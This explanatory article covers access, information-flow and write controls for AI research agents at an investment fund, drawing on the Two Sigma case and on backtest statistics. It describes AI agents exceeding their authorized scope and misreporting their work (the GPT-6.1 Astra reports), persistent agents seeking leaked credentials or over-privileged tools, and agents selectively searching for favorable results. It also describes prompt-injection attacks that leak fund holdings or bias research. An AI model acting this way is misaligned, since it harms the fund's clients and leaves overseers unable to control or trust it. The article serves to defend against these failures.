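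Miyamoto and colleagues then added a program that detected violations and sent the query back for up to three more attempts. Opus's violation rate fell to 0.48% on the Spider version and 5.02% on the BIRD version. At 0.48%, about five of an agent's 1,000 daily queries would still break the rules. A program that can detect a violation can also block the query. A query engine does this by comparing the tables and columns in the query with the entitlements on record, and its decision doesn't depend on the length of the policy or the wording of the request.

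Their own method prevents violations while the model writes a query. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a set of candidates. When the next token must name a column, the method removes from the candidates every column that the policy forbids at that point in the query. With this method, all three open models they tested had a violation rate of zero.

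However, the method works only on simple queries. It excludes window functions, for example, which analysts commonly use to calculate week-over-week growth. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Miyamoto and colleagues could not apply it to Claude. A permitted query can also return the wrong result. On questions the policy allowed, the largest open model returned the right result 48.2% of the time on the Spider version and 18.2% on the BIRD version.

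Telling the agent what it may read is still useful. Fei and Yang note that a database that only rejects forbidden queries leaves the user without an answer, even when a permitted query would have provided one. An agent that knows zip codes are off limits can group the spending by state instead. If the agent still writes a forbidden query, the engine rejects it and the fund loses a little time.

### Information barriers

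Investment firms that handle confidential deals use information barriers to separate the people who work on those deals from the people who trade public shares. In the United States, Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires advisers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information by the firm or its associated persons. Information is material, broadly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A firm can breach Section 204A even if nobody makes an illegal trade, because the duty concerns the policies and their enforcement. The section was written with people in mind, but the firm is responsible for its tools, so a policy that covers staff but not agents would leave a gap.

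An agent can cross the barrier much more easily than a person. Suppose the example fund's lending team uses the agent to summarize deal_files, and one file shows that a competitor is about to buy a restaurant chain. That afternoon, with the same memory, the agent searches for restaurant signals. It could misuse the merger information without mentioning it, by testing hypotheses about that chain first or choosing a version of the signal that ranks the chain highly. The finished code would refer only to card receipts and prices, so a reviewer who read every line would find nothing from deal_files.

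The fund should therefore run two agents with separate accounts, memories and caches, and never give the one that researches public shares access to deal_files. Some senior people are allowed to work on both sides of the barrier, so it is risky for an agent to use their logins. The intersection rule covers this case because the public-shares agent's own account excludes the files, no matter who asks.

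A refusal can reveal that a restricted file exists. If the agent requests papers on ten restaurant chains and gets "no such file" for nine and "access denied" for one, it has learned that the fund is working on a deal. The engine should give the same answer whether a file is missing or restricted.

Separate accounts don't help once someone copies a deal summary into an ordinary research folder. The fund then needs labels that pass from inputs to outputs. Any note, table or signal the agent produces after reading a file labeled "deal" gets the same label, and so does anything based on that output. A program then blocks any transfer of labeled material to public-equity research. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a related idea, sticky policies, in which restrictions on use stay attached to data when it moves from one organization to another.

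Labels tend to spread too far. If one file labeled "deal" enters a long session, everything the agent writes afterwards becomes restricted, including work unrelated to the deal. Staff will then want to remove labels, and the fund has to decide who may do so and on what grounds. A compliance officer could remove the "deal" label once the companies have announced the merger. It is much harder to decide whether a general lesson from twenty confidential deals still reveals anything about one of them. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of principled rules for relaxing labels as a gap in current methods.

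### Harm from permitted reads

An attacker can exploit an agent even if it reads only data it is entitled to read. Suppose the portfolio team asks whether the fund's restaurant holdings face higher food costs. The agent is allowed to read positions and filings, and it can open web pages. One filing contains hidden instructions for AI readers to add their fund's largest holdings to the end of a certain web address and open it. When the agent opens the page, the website's owner receives the list.

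The attack needs all three of private data (the fund's positions), untrusted text (the filing with the planted instruction) and a way to send information out (web access). Parkinson and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta" and cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

Each permission looks reasonable on its own, so a fund that reviews requests one at a time could approve all three. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the program that issues credentials keep a record for each session. Once an agent has read private data, the session counts as having private data until the fund deletes the session's context, even if the permission has expired. Any helper agents inherit the record. In their pricing scheme, the price of another permission is multiplied by 1/(1 −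 s), where s is the share of the dangerous combination that the session would have after the request. The factor is 1.5 for one of the three elements and 3 for two, and the program always refuses the third.

At the example fund, a session that has read both positions and filings would lose web access. Instead, one session with web access could collect public material on food costs, and a second, offline session could compare it with the fund's positions. The fund would need to look carefully for outbound channels, because a search query or a request to download a software package with a made-up name can carry data out.

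Blocking every outbound channel doesn't protect the research from manipulation. Suppose a shareholder in a restaurant chain publishes a web page that tells AI readers to disregard certain quarters as distorted by bad weather. In those quarters card receipts rose but the chain's sales disappointed. The agent leaves them out, the backtest improves and the fund buys the shares. The shareholder profits when the fund's purchases push up the price. All the reads were permitted and no data left the firm. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent, makes the general point that unsafe behavior can come from influence as well as content.

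### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control extends labels to cover trust as well as secrecy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes Fides, a system that gives data both a confidentiality label, which limits who may receive it, and an integrity label, which limits what it may influence. When an agent combines several inputs, the result takes the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest integrity label among them. The question about food costs could produce these labels:

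| Data | Who may receive it | May it direct the agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio team's request | Fund staff | Yes |
| Text of a filing | Anyone | No |
| Food costs extracted from the filing | Anyone | No |
| positions | Portfolio team | Yes |
| Report that combines food costs with positions | Portfolio team | No |

First, a model that has seen only the team's request writes the plan. In CaMeL and Fides, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the plan is code, which ordinary software can analyze before it runs to check whether it serves the user's goal. Here the code would find the restaurant companies in positions, extract food costs from each filing, calculate the exposure and write a report.

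The program then needs a model to read the filings. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a two-model pattern, which it credits to Simon Willison. The model that reads untrusted text has no tools, so an instruction planted in a filing can't make it open a web page. A second model has tools but never sees the untrusted text. The fund could require the first model to return a single number for each filing, which would make it hard for a planted instruction to reach the rest of the plan.

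The program keeps the labels attached to the data as it calculates. Before each tool call, it compares the data's labels with the rules for that tool. It would deliver the finished report to the portfolio team but block any web request containing part of it, because an outside website may receive only public data. It would also prevent the text of a filing from determining which tool is called next.

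In the two-model pattern, the model that reads documents can never look anything up. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets that model use tools but tightens its permissions after it reads untrusted data. The agent could query card_spend freely at first, then lose its outbound tools when it opens the first filing.

Ji and colleagues tested how well their own system, SEAgent, stops attacks and how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. SEAgent attaches fixed labels to agents, tools and document stores, and records how information moves between them. It then applies written rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user. In tests, no attack from two public collections succeeded, and SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no protection. An earlier system called IsolateGPT, which puts each tool behind its own language model, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than the unprotected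 agent and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate work that needed several tools. Good protection therefore doesn't have to make an agent much less useful, though the comparison comes from SEAgent's developers.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds that methods which track individual variables or run the model several times also add substantial delay. This would rule them out for an agent that has to answer in seconds, but the delay is probably acceptable for a research agent that works overnight.

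The zero success rate does not guarantee protection against the planted web page about bad weather, because Ji and colleagues define an attack as an action beyond what the user's task requires. Dropping a few quarters from a study is an ordinary part of research, so an agent could do it for a bad reason without taking any forbidden action. Similarly, a model that may return only a number can return the wrong number. The integrity label at least shows that the signal depends on text written by outsiders. The fund could then check the extracted figures against a second source, or repeat the research without the suspicious document and see whether the signal changes. Either check takes time, so it makes sense to reserve them for signals that are close to receiving money.

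### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

Internal tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Astra give reason to doubt Ji and colleagues' assumption that an agent stays within its permissions unless hostile text leads it astray. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release.

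The behavior seems connected to persistence, which users want. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance this against staying within scope. The press reports don't cover how often the model overstepped.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a broader test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. This is less serious than breaking out of a sandbox, but it allows more damage if something else goes wrong.

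At the example fund, the agent might decide that it needs zip codes to separate a chain's city restaurants from its suburban ones. The engine would refuse the query, but a persistent agent could then look for an old export of card_spend in a shared folder, try a password that a researcher left in some code, or ask another agent with wider access to run the query. A filter for planted instructions would find none, because the agent would be trying to do its job well.

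The fund can close these routes in advance. The sandbox should contain only the credential for the current task, and the storage system should reject requests that bypass the catalog. When one agent asks another for data, the second should apply the first one's permissions as well as its own. The harness can also stop the run after several refusals and ask the researcher whether the task needs the data. If it does, the owner of the table can change the template, and the agent can continue with a credential that covers the new column.

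## Write access: the Two Sigma case and changes made through reviewed branches

Limits on what the agent can read don't stop it from changing live_parameters, so the example fund needs separate limits on what it can write. Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, let its employees change a similar store of numbers for years. An AI agent with the same access could do the same damage, even by accident.

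### The open database at Two Sigma

Two Sigma trades on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers in the United States. According to the SEC's order, the firm kept the code of its models in a controlled file but stored the parameters, the numbers the code uses to calculate a forecast, in a database called celFS with unrestricted read and write access.

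Parameters can matter as much as code. Suppose the example fund scores restaurant shares with this rule:

score = a × growth in card receipts + b × recent change in share price

The fund approves the rule with a = 1 and b = 0. If someone later sets a to 0 and b to 1, the signal follows share prices instead of card receipts, even though nobody has changed the code.

Two Sigma employees warned about the database in 2019. In May 2022 someone overwrote parameters in it, and in June the firm introduced a ticket process for changes. Each request was then in writing, but the firm applied the changes without review.

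The order found that 14 models had unauthorized changes. Some clients gained more than $400 million as a result, while others fell short by about $165 million, which the firm repaid. An alarm triggered only by losses would have missed the accounts that gained. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, not all of it for the models. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) reports that the firm also broke a whistleblower rule by making departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

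Those are findings in a settlement with the firm. In September 2025 the SEC separately sued Jian Wu, the former Two Sigma researcher who allegedly changed the models, and no court has ruled on that case. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique. Copies are dangerous because a firm believes it has two independent reasons to buy a share when it has only one. If the example fund allots $20 million to each of two signals that turn out to be the same, it has invested $40 million based on one idea.

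The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the office alleges that Wu changed parameters after the firm had approved and released his models, and that he had tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Prosecutors put his inflated pay for the year at about $23 million. Wu said in a court filing that he had earned $2.8 million the year before, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*.

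In that December 2023 filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses, blaming the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions. He said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. His description of the controls broadly matches the SEC's findings, but that doesn't establish whether he deceived anyone. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and there appears to be no public report since of an arrest, plea or verdict.

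Whatever the verdict, an agent with access to the same database could change a live parameter because it misread a request or found a value that did better in a backtest. If the allegation about test data is true, locking the parameters after approval would have stopped only part of the scheme, because the firm would still have approved the models on misleading results.

### Binding an approval to one version

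Controlling the code was not enough to control how Two Sigma's models behaved, because anyone with access to the database could change the models' parameters. An approval should therefore cover one exact version of the code, parameters and test data together, and lapse when any of them changes.

A content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, makes this practical. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The chance that an unrelated file has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

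The fund can calculate a hash for each part, join them and hash the result:

release ID = H(H(code) + H(parameters) + H(test data))

H stands for the hash function and + for joining two strings. The reviewer approves the release ID. The table shows what happens if someone then swaps a and b in the restaurant rule. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Part | Approved version | After the swap |
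|---|---|---|
| Code | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Parameters | a94b | 03df |
| Test data | 52f8 | 52f8 |
| Release ID | e6b0 | 91ca |

Before it trades, the production program recalculates the release ID and looks it up in the list of approvals. The list has no entry for 91ca, so the program rejects the new parameters, which a check of the code alone would have missed.

To make the check reliable, the fund has to give parameters a fixed format, because 0.5 and 0.50 are equal but produce different hashes. The same code can also behave differently with other software packages. In Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, a clash between two packages broke a pipeline. The release ID should therefore cover the versions of the packages and the test program.

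The backtest reads a fixed set of rows, which the fund can hash. But a live signal has to read new card purchases every morning, and the fund can't approve a hash of data that doesn't exist yet. For live data, the release can specify only which tables the signal reads and which checks each day's rows must pass.

Someone who can edit both the parameters and the list of approvals can defeat the scheme by adding an entry for 91ca. The list therefore has to be stored where neither the agent nor the researcher can edit it. The reviewer can also sign each release ID with a private key, so that the production program can detect an entry that someone else added.

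If the production program checks the parameter file and then opens it again to trade, someone could replace the file in between. The program should read the file once, hash what it read and trade on that copy.

A matching hash proves that the fund is running the model the reviewer approved, but that model may still be bad. If a researcher tests a model on misleading data, the hash identifies that data, so a colleague can see what the test read and repeat it on the standard tables. The fund could go further and accept only backtests that its own program has run on prices_research.

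Tagliabue and Greco's platform partly addresses this problem. It identifies each run by a copy of the code and the state of the tables when the run starts. This covers the parameters if they are stored in the code or those tables, but not if they are in a separate database, as they were at Two Sigma.

### Four levels of write access

Binding protects the last step, when a program loads a signal to trade. The fund also has to decide what the agent may change before then, which can differ from table to table.

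| Level | What the agent can change | What a mistake can affect | Use at the example fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Only people who act on what the agent writes | positions, deal_files, prices_holdout |
| Private scratch space | Its own files and tables | Its own work, and anyone who copies from it | Draft code and intermediate results |
| Data branch | An isolated version of permitted tables | That branch, until someone merges it | Corrections to card_spend, proposals for live_parameters |
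| Production | Tables that live programs read | The fund's next trades | No agent |

An agent without write access can still describe a change for a person to enter by hand. This suits a rare change to a single number but works badly for correcting 40,000 card purchases. The person can also make typing errors.

Scratch space lets the agent save results without touching shared tables, but its copies go out of date. If the agent copies card_spend on Monday and the vendor corrects the original on Tuesday, the agent keeps working with the old figures. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams constantly move rows between development and production and improvise ways to reconcile them. A live program may also start to read a useful scratch table, which in effect gives the agent write access to production that nobody granted. The fund should therefore block production accounts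 from reading scratch space.

A branch starts from the current production tables, so the agent does not work on an outdated copy, and its changes can be merged back. Live programs continue to read the production version, which Sheng and colleagues call main.

The fund still has to restrict what the agent can do on its branch. A new branch refers to every table in the lakehouse, including deal_files, so the catalog must apply the same read rules there as on main. If the agent may correct prices_research on its branch and then run a backtest there, it could improve the result by removing a few days on which the strategy lost money as apparent errors. The test program should therefore take its prices from main, even when it takes the signal from the branch.

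### From branch to merge

Bauplan Labs, Tagliabue and Greco's company, has described its version of this process in several papers. GitLake is the part of its lakehouse that tracks versions. Its design borrows from Git, a program software developers use to record changes to code and combine their work.

The tables use Apache Iceberg, an open format that records each change to a table as a new snapshot. Iceberg tracks each table separately, while GitLake adds commits that each list the current snapshot of every table in the lakehouse and point to the previous commit. A branch is a movable pointer to the latest commit in a chain of commits. Creating a branch copies no data because the new pointer refers to the same commit as main. If card_spend takes up 2 terabytes and the agent adds 1 gigabyte of rows, the branch needs about 1 gigabyte of extra storage.

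Each commit is identified by a hash, but Sheng and colleagues don't specify what goes into it. A fund that wants to use the hash in a release ID should check that it depends on the contents of the data files. Otherwise, the fund might not be able to tell from the hash that someone had replaced a file in storage.

The agent then starts a run. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) explains that the platform opens a temporary branch, fetches the source rows, executes the agent's code and writes the results to that branch. The code runs in isolated functions that cannot reach the internet. If every step succeeds, the platform merges the temporary branch into the branch where the agent started the run. If a step fails, the original branch remains unchanged and the temporary branch stays open so that someone can find the fault.

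The temporary branch matters when a job writes several tables. Suppose the fund's pipeline removes duplicates from card_spend, adds up weekly receipts, and then calculates scores. If the pipeline wrote directly to main and failed after the first step, a live program could combine the new purchases with last week's totals. Each table would be valid on its own, so checking them individually would not reveal the mismatch. With a temporary branch, the live program reads either all three new tables or none.

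This convenience can also bypass review. An agent with permission to start a run on main publishes its results as soon as the code finishes without an error. The sample script in *GitLake* also merges its own branch into main once a run and a verification step have succeeded. So a person reviews the change only if the fund denies the agent write access to main. This restriction has to cover merging into main, starting runs on it and restoring old versions of its tables, since each of these changes what live programs read.

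In Tagliabue and colleagues' example, an engineer writes the verifier and registers it in the platform. The platform runs it after the agent has finished, and an engineer then confirms the merge. The agent should not be able to edit the verifier, for the same reason it should not be able to edit its own backtest.

A verifier that checks only the requested result can miss damage elsewhere. An agent might fix the duplicates in card_spend but also delete a table that seemed unneeded. *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method to evaluate agents on Bauplan. A program creates a branch and records its latest commit before the agent starts. Afterwards, the program examines the commands the agent issued, including any forbidden ones, and can check the changes to the tables commit by commit. The fund could apply the same method to real work and reject any branch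 that changes a table outside the task.

Schneider and colleagues had a language model write the tasks and the verifiers, and domain experts then checked a sample. This saves time in an evaluation, where a bad verifier produces a wrong score, but at the fund a bad verifier could let damaged data into production. The owner of the table should therefore at least read and approve every verifier that a model drafts.

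The merge updates the catalog without moving any data files. It applies the branch's changes to main in one step, unless they conflict with changes someone else made in the meantime. The agent does not have permission to merge, so a person who does can inspect the differences first.

### Production figures and a counterexample

Three of the six people who wrote *GitLake* work at Bauplan, and the other papers also come largely from the company. Sheng and colleagues report that Bauplan has run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of branches. Creating a branch reportedly takes no more than about 80 milliseconds in 95% of cases, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. The total number of branches is hard to reconcile with the weekly pace unless that pace is very recent, so both figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

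Conflicts are rare, at about ten in 100,000 merge attempts. Sheng and colleagues also report that, in their own benchmark, comparable functions in Snowflake and Databricks, two large data platforms, are 100 times slower than GitLake. A research team that creates 50 branches a day would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to a firm whose agents create thousands.

None of these figures measures safety, because they don't include how many harmful changes the verifiers stopped, how many the reviewers caught or how many reached production. Tagliabue and Greco's 2025 prototype was only a demonstration and doesn't supply this evidence either. The case for withholding merge permission rests mainly on how permissions work, since an agent that cannot write to main by any route cannot damage it directly, however poor its judgment. The restriction also matters in practice, because deletions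 and merges dominated the branch operations in a sample of Bauplan's production logs from May 2026, according to Schneider and colleagues.

Sheng and colleagues also checked their own design for faults. They described it in Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. Alloy found a sequence that broke their rule that main should never contain a half-finished pipeline.

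The sequence begins with a failed run, which leaves its temporary branch open. A second agent starts a new branch from the failed one and later merges its work into main. At the example fund, it could happen like this:

| Step | Where | Cleaned purchases | Weekly receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | main | Old | Old |
| The first agent's run fails halfway | Failed branch | New | Old |
| The second agent branches from there to work on filings | Second agent's branch | New | Old |
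| The second agent's branch is ready and someone merges it | main | New | Old |

The second agent may have done its own task correctly. The verifier for filings passes, and a reviewer who looks only at filings sees a good change. But the merge also brings in the new purchases from the failed run, so live signals combine them with old totals. Bauplan's guarantee that a pipeline publishes all its tables or none holds for a single run but can fail when one agent builds on another's unfinished work.

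A ban on branches from other branches would prevent this. Sheng and colleagues are reluctant to impose one because such branches are useful. If the second step of a long pipeline fails, an agent could branch from the first step's result, fix the fault and continue without repeating the earlier work. They call their findings preliminary and leave the solution to future work.

The fund could mark failed branches. Agents could still branch from them to investigate, but the platform would refuse to merge anything that descends from a failed run until the whole pipeline had succeeded. The verifier should also compare the complete branch with main, so that it catches an unexpected change to the purchases in a proposal about filings. Both rules take some computing time, but this seems worthwhile for a fund that trades on the tables every morning.

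### A proposed change to live_parameters

Suppose the restaurant signal is live with a capital limit of $20 million. It compares card receipts in the latest four weeks with those in the previous four. The agent finds that public holidays distort comparisons over such short periods and proposes using eight weeks instead.

The research agent's usual account has no access to live_parameters. The fund therefore creates a separate account for proposals, which can read the restaurant signal's settings and change them on a branch. It divides the other permissions among people and a small merge program:

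| Operation | Agent | Researcher who directs it | Independent reviewer | Merge program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the settings on a branch | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the verifier | No | No | No | No |
| Approve a release ID | No | No | Yes | No |
| Merge into main | No | No | No | Only with a valid approval |

The head of risk owns the verifier and is the only person who can edit it. The merge program is ordinary software with no language model, so nobody can get an exception by arguing for one.

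The agent creates a branch from main, changes the period from four weeks to eight and commits the change. The fund's test program then runs the backtest with the new setting, and the verifier checks that:

- the period is the only value that differs from main
- the new period is between two and 13 weeks
- the capital limit is still $20 million
- the code and package versions match the approved ones
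- the backtest read its prices and card data from main.

The platform also calculates yesterday's positions with both settings. Suppose the longer period would have moved $3 million of the $20 million into different shares. The reviewer receives this figure, the one changed number, the backtest, the agent's explanation and the number of other periods the agent tried. If the proposal looks sound, the reviewer signs its release ID.

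An hour later, the agent finds that ten weeks does slightly better and updates the branch. It may well be right, and the verifier passes the change because ten weeks is within the permitted range. But the new parameters give a different release ID, and the merge program finds no approval for it. The reviewer has to look at the new version, or the agent has to return to the approved one. Two Sigma's ticket process would have let such a change through.

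Someone else may also change main while the reviewer is reading. For example, the fund may cut the signal's limit from $20 million to $10 million. A merge that replaced the whole table with the agent's version would restore the old limit, and even one that kept both changes would create a combination that nobody had approved. The merge program should therefore reject the merge if live_parameters has changed on main since the agent created its branch. The agent can then start again from the current version, which takes seconds, and the fund repeats the checks and the approval. New rows in card_spend need not block the merge, because they arrive every day and the release ID already identifies the rows that the backtest read.

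If nothing has changed, the program merges the proposal. The next morning the production program reads the eight-week setting, calculates the release ID and finds the approval. If someone had altered the setting overnight by another route, such as logging in with an old database password, the IDs would not match. The program would then keep the last approved settings and alert the staff.

The process still depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer signs every proposal without reading it, the release ID is no more of a safeguard than the ticket in the Two Sigma case, although the records are better.

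### Reverting a merge

If the eight-week setting turns out to be a mistake, a person can revert the affected table on main to its state before the merge, as the sample script in *GitLake* does for one table. GitLake stores commits separately from the tables they describe, so a person can restore a table even after an agent has deleted it.

Restoring a whole table may also undo later changes. If the fund merged the restaurant change on Monday and approved changes to three other signals on Tuesday, returning live_parameters to its Monday morning version would undo all four. It is safer to create a new branch from the current main, reset only the restaurant setting and merge that branch. The fund can allow this without a full new review if the merge program confirms that the resulting release ID already has an approval that nobody has withdrawn.

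In an emergency, the fund may prefer to restore the whole table at once and repair the other signals later. A person on duty needs permission to do that, but the agent does not need to have it. An agent that could revert main could bring back a setting the fund had abandoned for losing money, and an old approval might still match that setting. The fund should therefore withdraw a setting's approval when it retires the setting.

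Reverting a parameter also causes new trades. If the longer period moved $3 million into different shares, restoring the old setting will probably move much of it back, and the fund will pay trading costs again.

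## Statistical tests before approval: many trials and withheld data

The reviewer of the eight-week setting was told how many other periods the agent had tried, because the best of 50 settings is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance. After thousands of tests, an agent will almost certainly have some excellent backtests, even if all its ideas are worthless.

### The best of many worthless signals

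Firms often judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, such as government notes, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Analysts usually quote it per year. A worthless signal has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but luck moves its measured ratio up or down, typically by about 0.32 over ten years (1 divided by the square root of 10).

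Someone who tests many worthless signals and keeps the best one selects the luckiest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate how good it will look:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y

- N is the number of independent signals tested.
- y is the number of years of data.
- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.
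- Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) stays below with probability p.

For 10 signals, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79, and the bracket comes to 1.57. Dividing by the square root of 10, for ten years of data, gives an expected best ratio of about 0.5. For 1,000 signals, the bracket comes to 3.26 and the expected best ratio to about 1.0. A ratio of 1.0 would be impressive if the fund had tested only one signal, because a worthless signal would reach it over ten years less than once in 1,000 attempts, but it is about what luck alone would produce as the best of 1,000.

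When the data cover fewer years, it takes fewer trials to find a worthless signal that looks good by chance. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, the best of 45 independent trials can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if every signal is worthless. With two years of data, seven trials are enough.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a backtest for the search behind it. Their score lies between 0 and 1:

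DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

SR is the signal's Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of days, and Z gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. SR₀ is the highest daily Sharpe ratio to expect among N worthless signals. The fund calculates it by multiplying the bracket in the first formula by the standard deviation of the daily Sharpe ratios across all its trials. The skewness g₃ and the kurtosis g₄, which describe the shape of the returns, lower the score of a promising signal that earns small, steady gains and occasionally loses heavily.

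Suppose the restaurant signal has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over ten years, its returns are normally distributed, and the Sharpe ratios of the trials vary only as much as chance would produce.

| Independent trials | Expected best annual ratio from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.54 | 0.14 |

If the fund requires a deflated score of 0.95, the same backtest passes after 10 trials and fails after 100. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the test to a strategy that trades PepsiCo against Coca-Cola shares. The best of 901 versions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated score of 0.423. A score below 0.5 means this version did worse than the best of 901 worthless versions would be expected to do.

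The number of trials in these formulas means the number of independent trials, and an agent's trials are rarely independent. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and tested 8,800 monthly trading rules on them, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and the direction of the bet. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the probability of a true ratio below 0 at under 1%. The formula gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, and 1.27 for roughly 100. One random series gives only a rough estimate of the number of independent rules, but it makes sense that it is below 8,800, because rules that buy on the 11th and the 12th business day make nearly the same trades.

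A fund that entered the raw count would therefore reject too many good signals. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials, and *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) estimates that number by grouping similar trials. The fund should fix its grouping method before the search starts. Otherwise, someone could choose the grouping that lets a favorite signal pass.

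### Trials that nobody counts

The raw number of trials is also hard to count correctly. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports finding no earlier language-model trading system that corrected its results for the number of trials in its own search. The harness at the example fund can log every run of the official test program, including the failures. But the agent can also read prices_research and, with a few lines of code in the sandbox, compare a new score with later returns. If it tests 990 signals this way and submits the best 10 to the test program, the log will contain only 10 trials.

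The fund can fix this with permissions. It could let the agent explore the older half of prices_research freely and give only the test program access to the newer half. The fund would then not treat results from the older half as evidence, and it would count every run on the newer half.

Experiments outside finance suggest that some agents search for favorable results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents repeat a study of employment and let them choose among several measures and statistical designs. For each of four employment measures and two designs, they chose the option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. A reviewer may not notice such a search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents searched selectively through possible analyses, and many of their final reports passed a methodological review.

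The evidence is mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the spread of two agents' estimates barely changed when they were told to look for results that supported a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping margins of error. But the first agent changed its overall verdict, in one run by treating a p-value of 0.10 as good enough. This is a reason for the fund to have a program apply the threshold.

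People can also lead an agent to discard unfavorable data. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), staff testing product changes asked an agent whether they could justify removing a particular date, and the agent sometimes recommended dropping unfavorable days. Their company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

### Access to the holdout

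Even if the fund counts its trials correctly, it can only estimate how much luck helped. A test on prices_holdout is more direct, provided that those prices did not influence the signal's design.

The fund already denies the agent read access to prices_holdout, but this isn't enough if the agent can call a scoring tool as often as it likes. If the table covers two years and the agent sees the score for each of 1,000 independent worthless signals, the best is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3. Hiding the scores helps only a little. If the tool reports only whether the ratio exceeds 1, a worthless signal has an 8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 56%. Bailey and colleagues make the same objection to holdout tests in general, because these tests don't account for the number of earlier attempts.

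A sealed holdout allows one test. The agent submits the release ID, and a separate program runs the signal on prices_holdout, which only that program's account can read, and sends the result to the reviewer. The agent shouldn't see the result, even after a failure, because it could use the information in its next attempt. The researcher can leak the result just as easily by telling the agent to try again with less weight on small chains.

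In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) used withheld data to test language models that forecast share prices from company news. They trained their own model on S&P 500 news from July 2024 to June 2025, made their choices using the next two quarters, and then recorded a hash of the plan and the analysis code. A lock on the price data for January to July 2026 checked that hash before releasing the test results, and logged every read.

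The model's daily correlation between forecasts and returns fell from 0.055 and 0.065 in the two earlier quarters to 0.020 in the sealed test, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A fault peculiar to one model doesn't explain the decline well, because every model with a clearly positive result in the last quarter of 2025 also declined. No strategy in the plan survived trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio. Dehkordi and colleagues afterwards selected rules using the two earlier quarters. Some of these had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in those quarters but failed on the 2026 data. The test lasted only seven months, so it can't show that the signals were worthless, but the two good quarters were clearly weak evidence.

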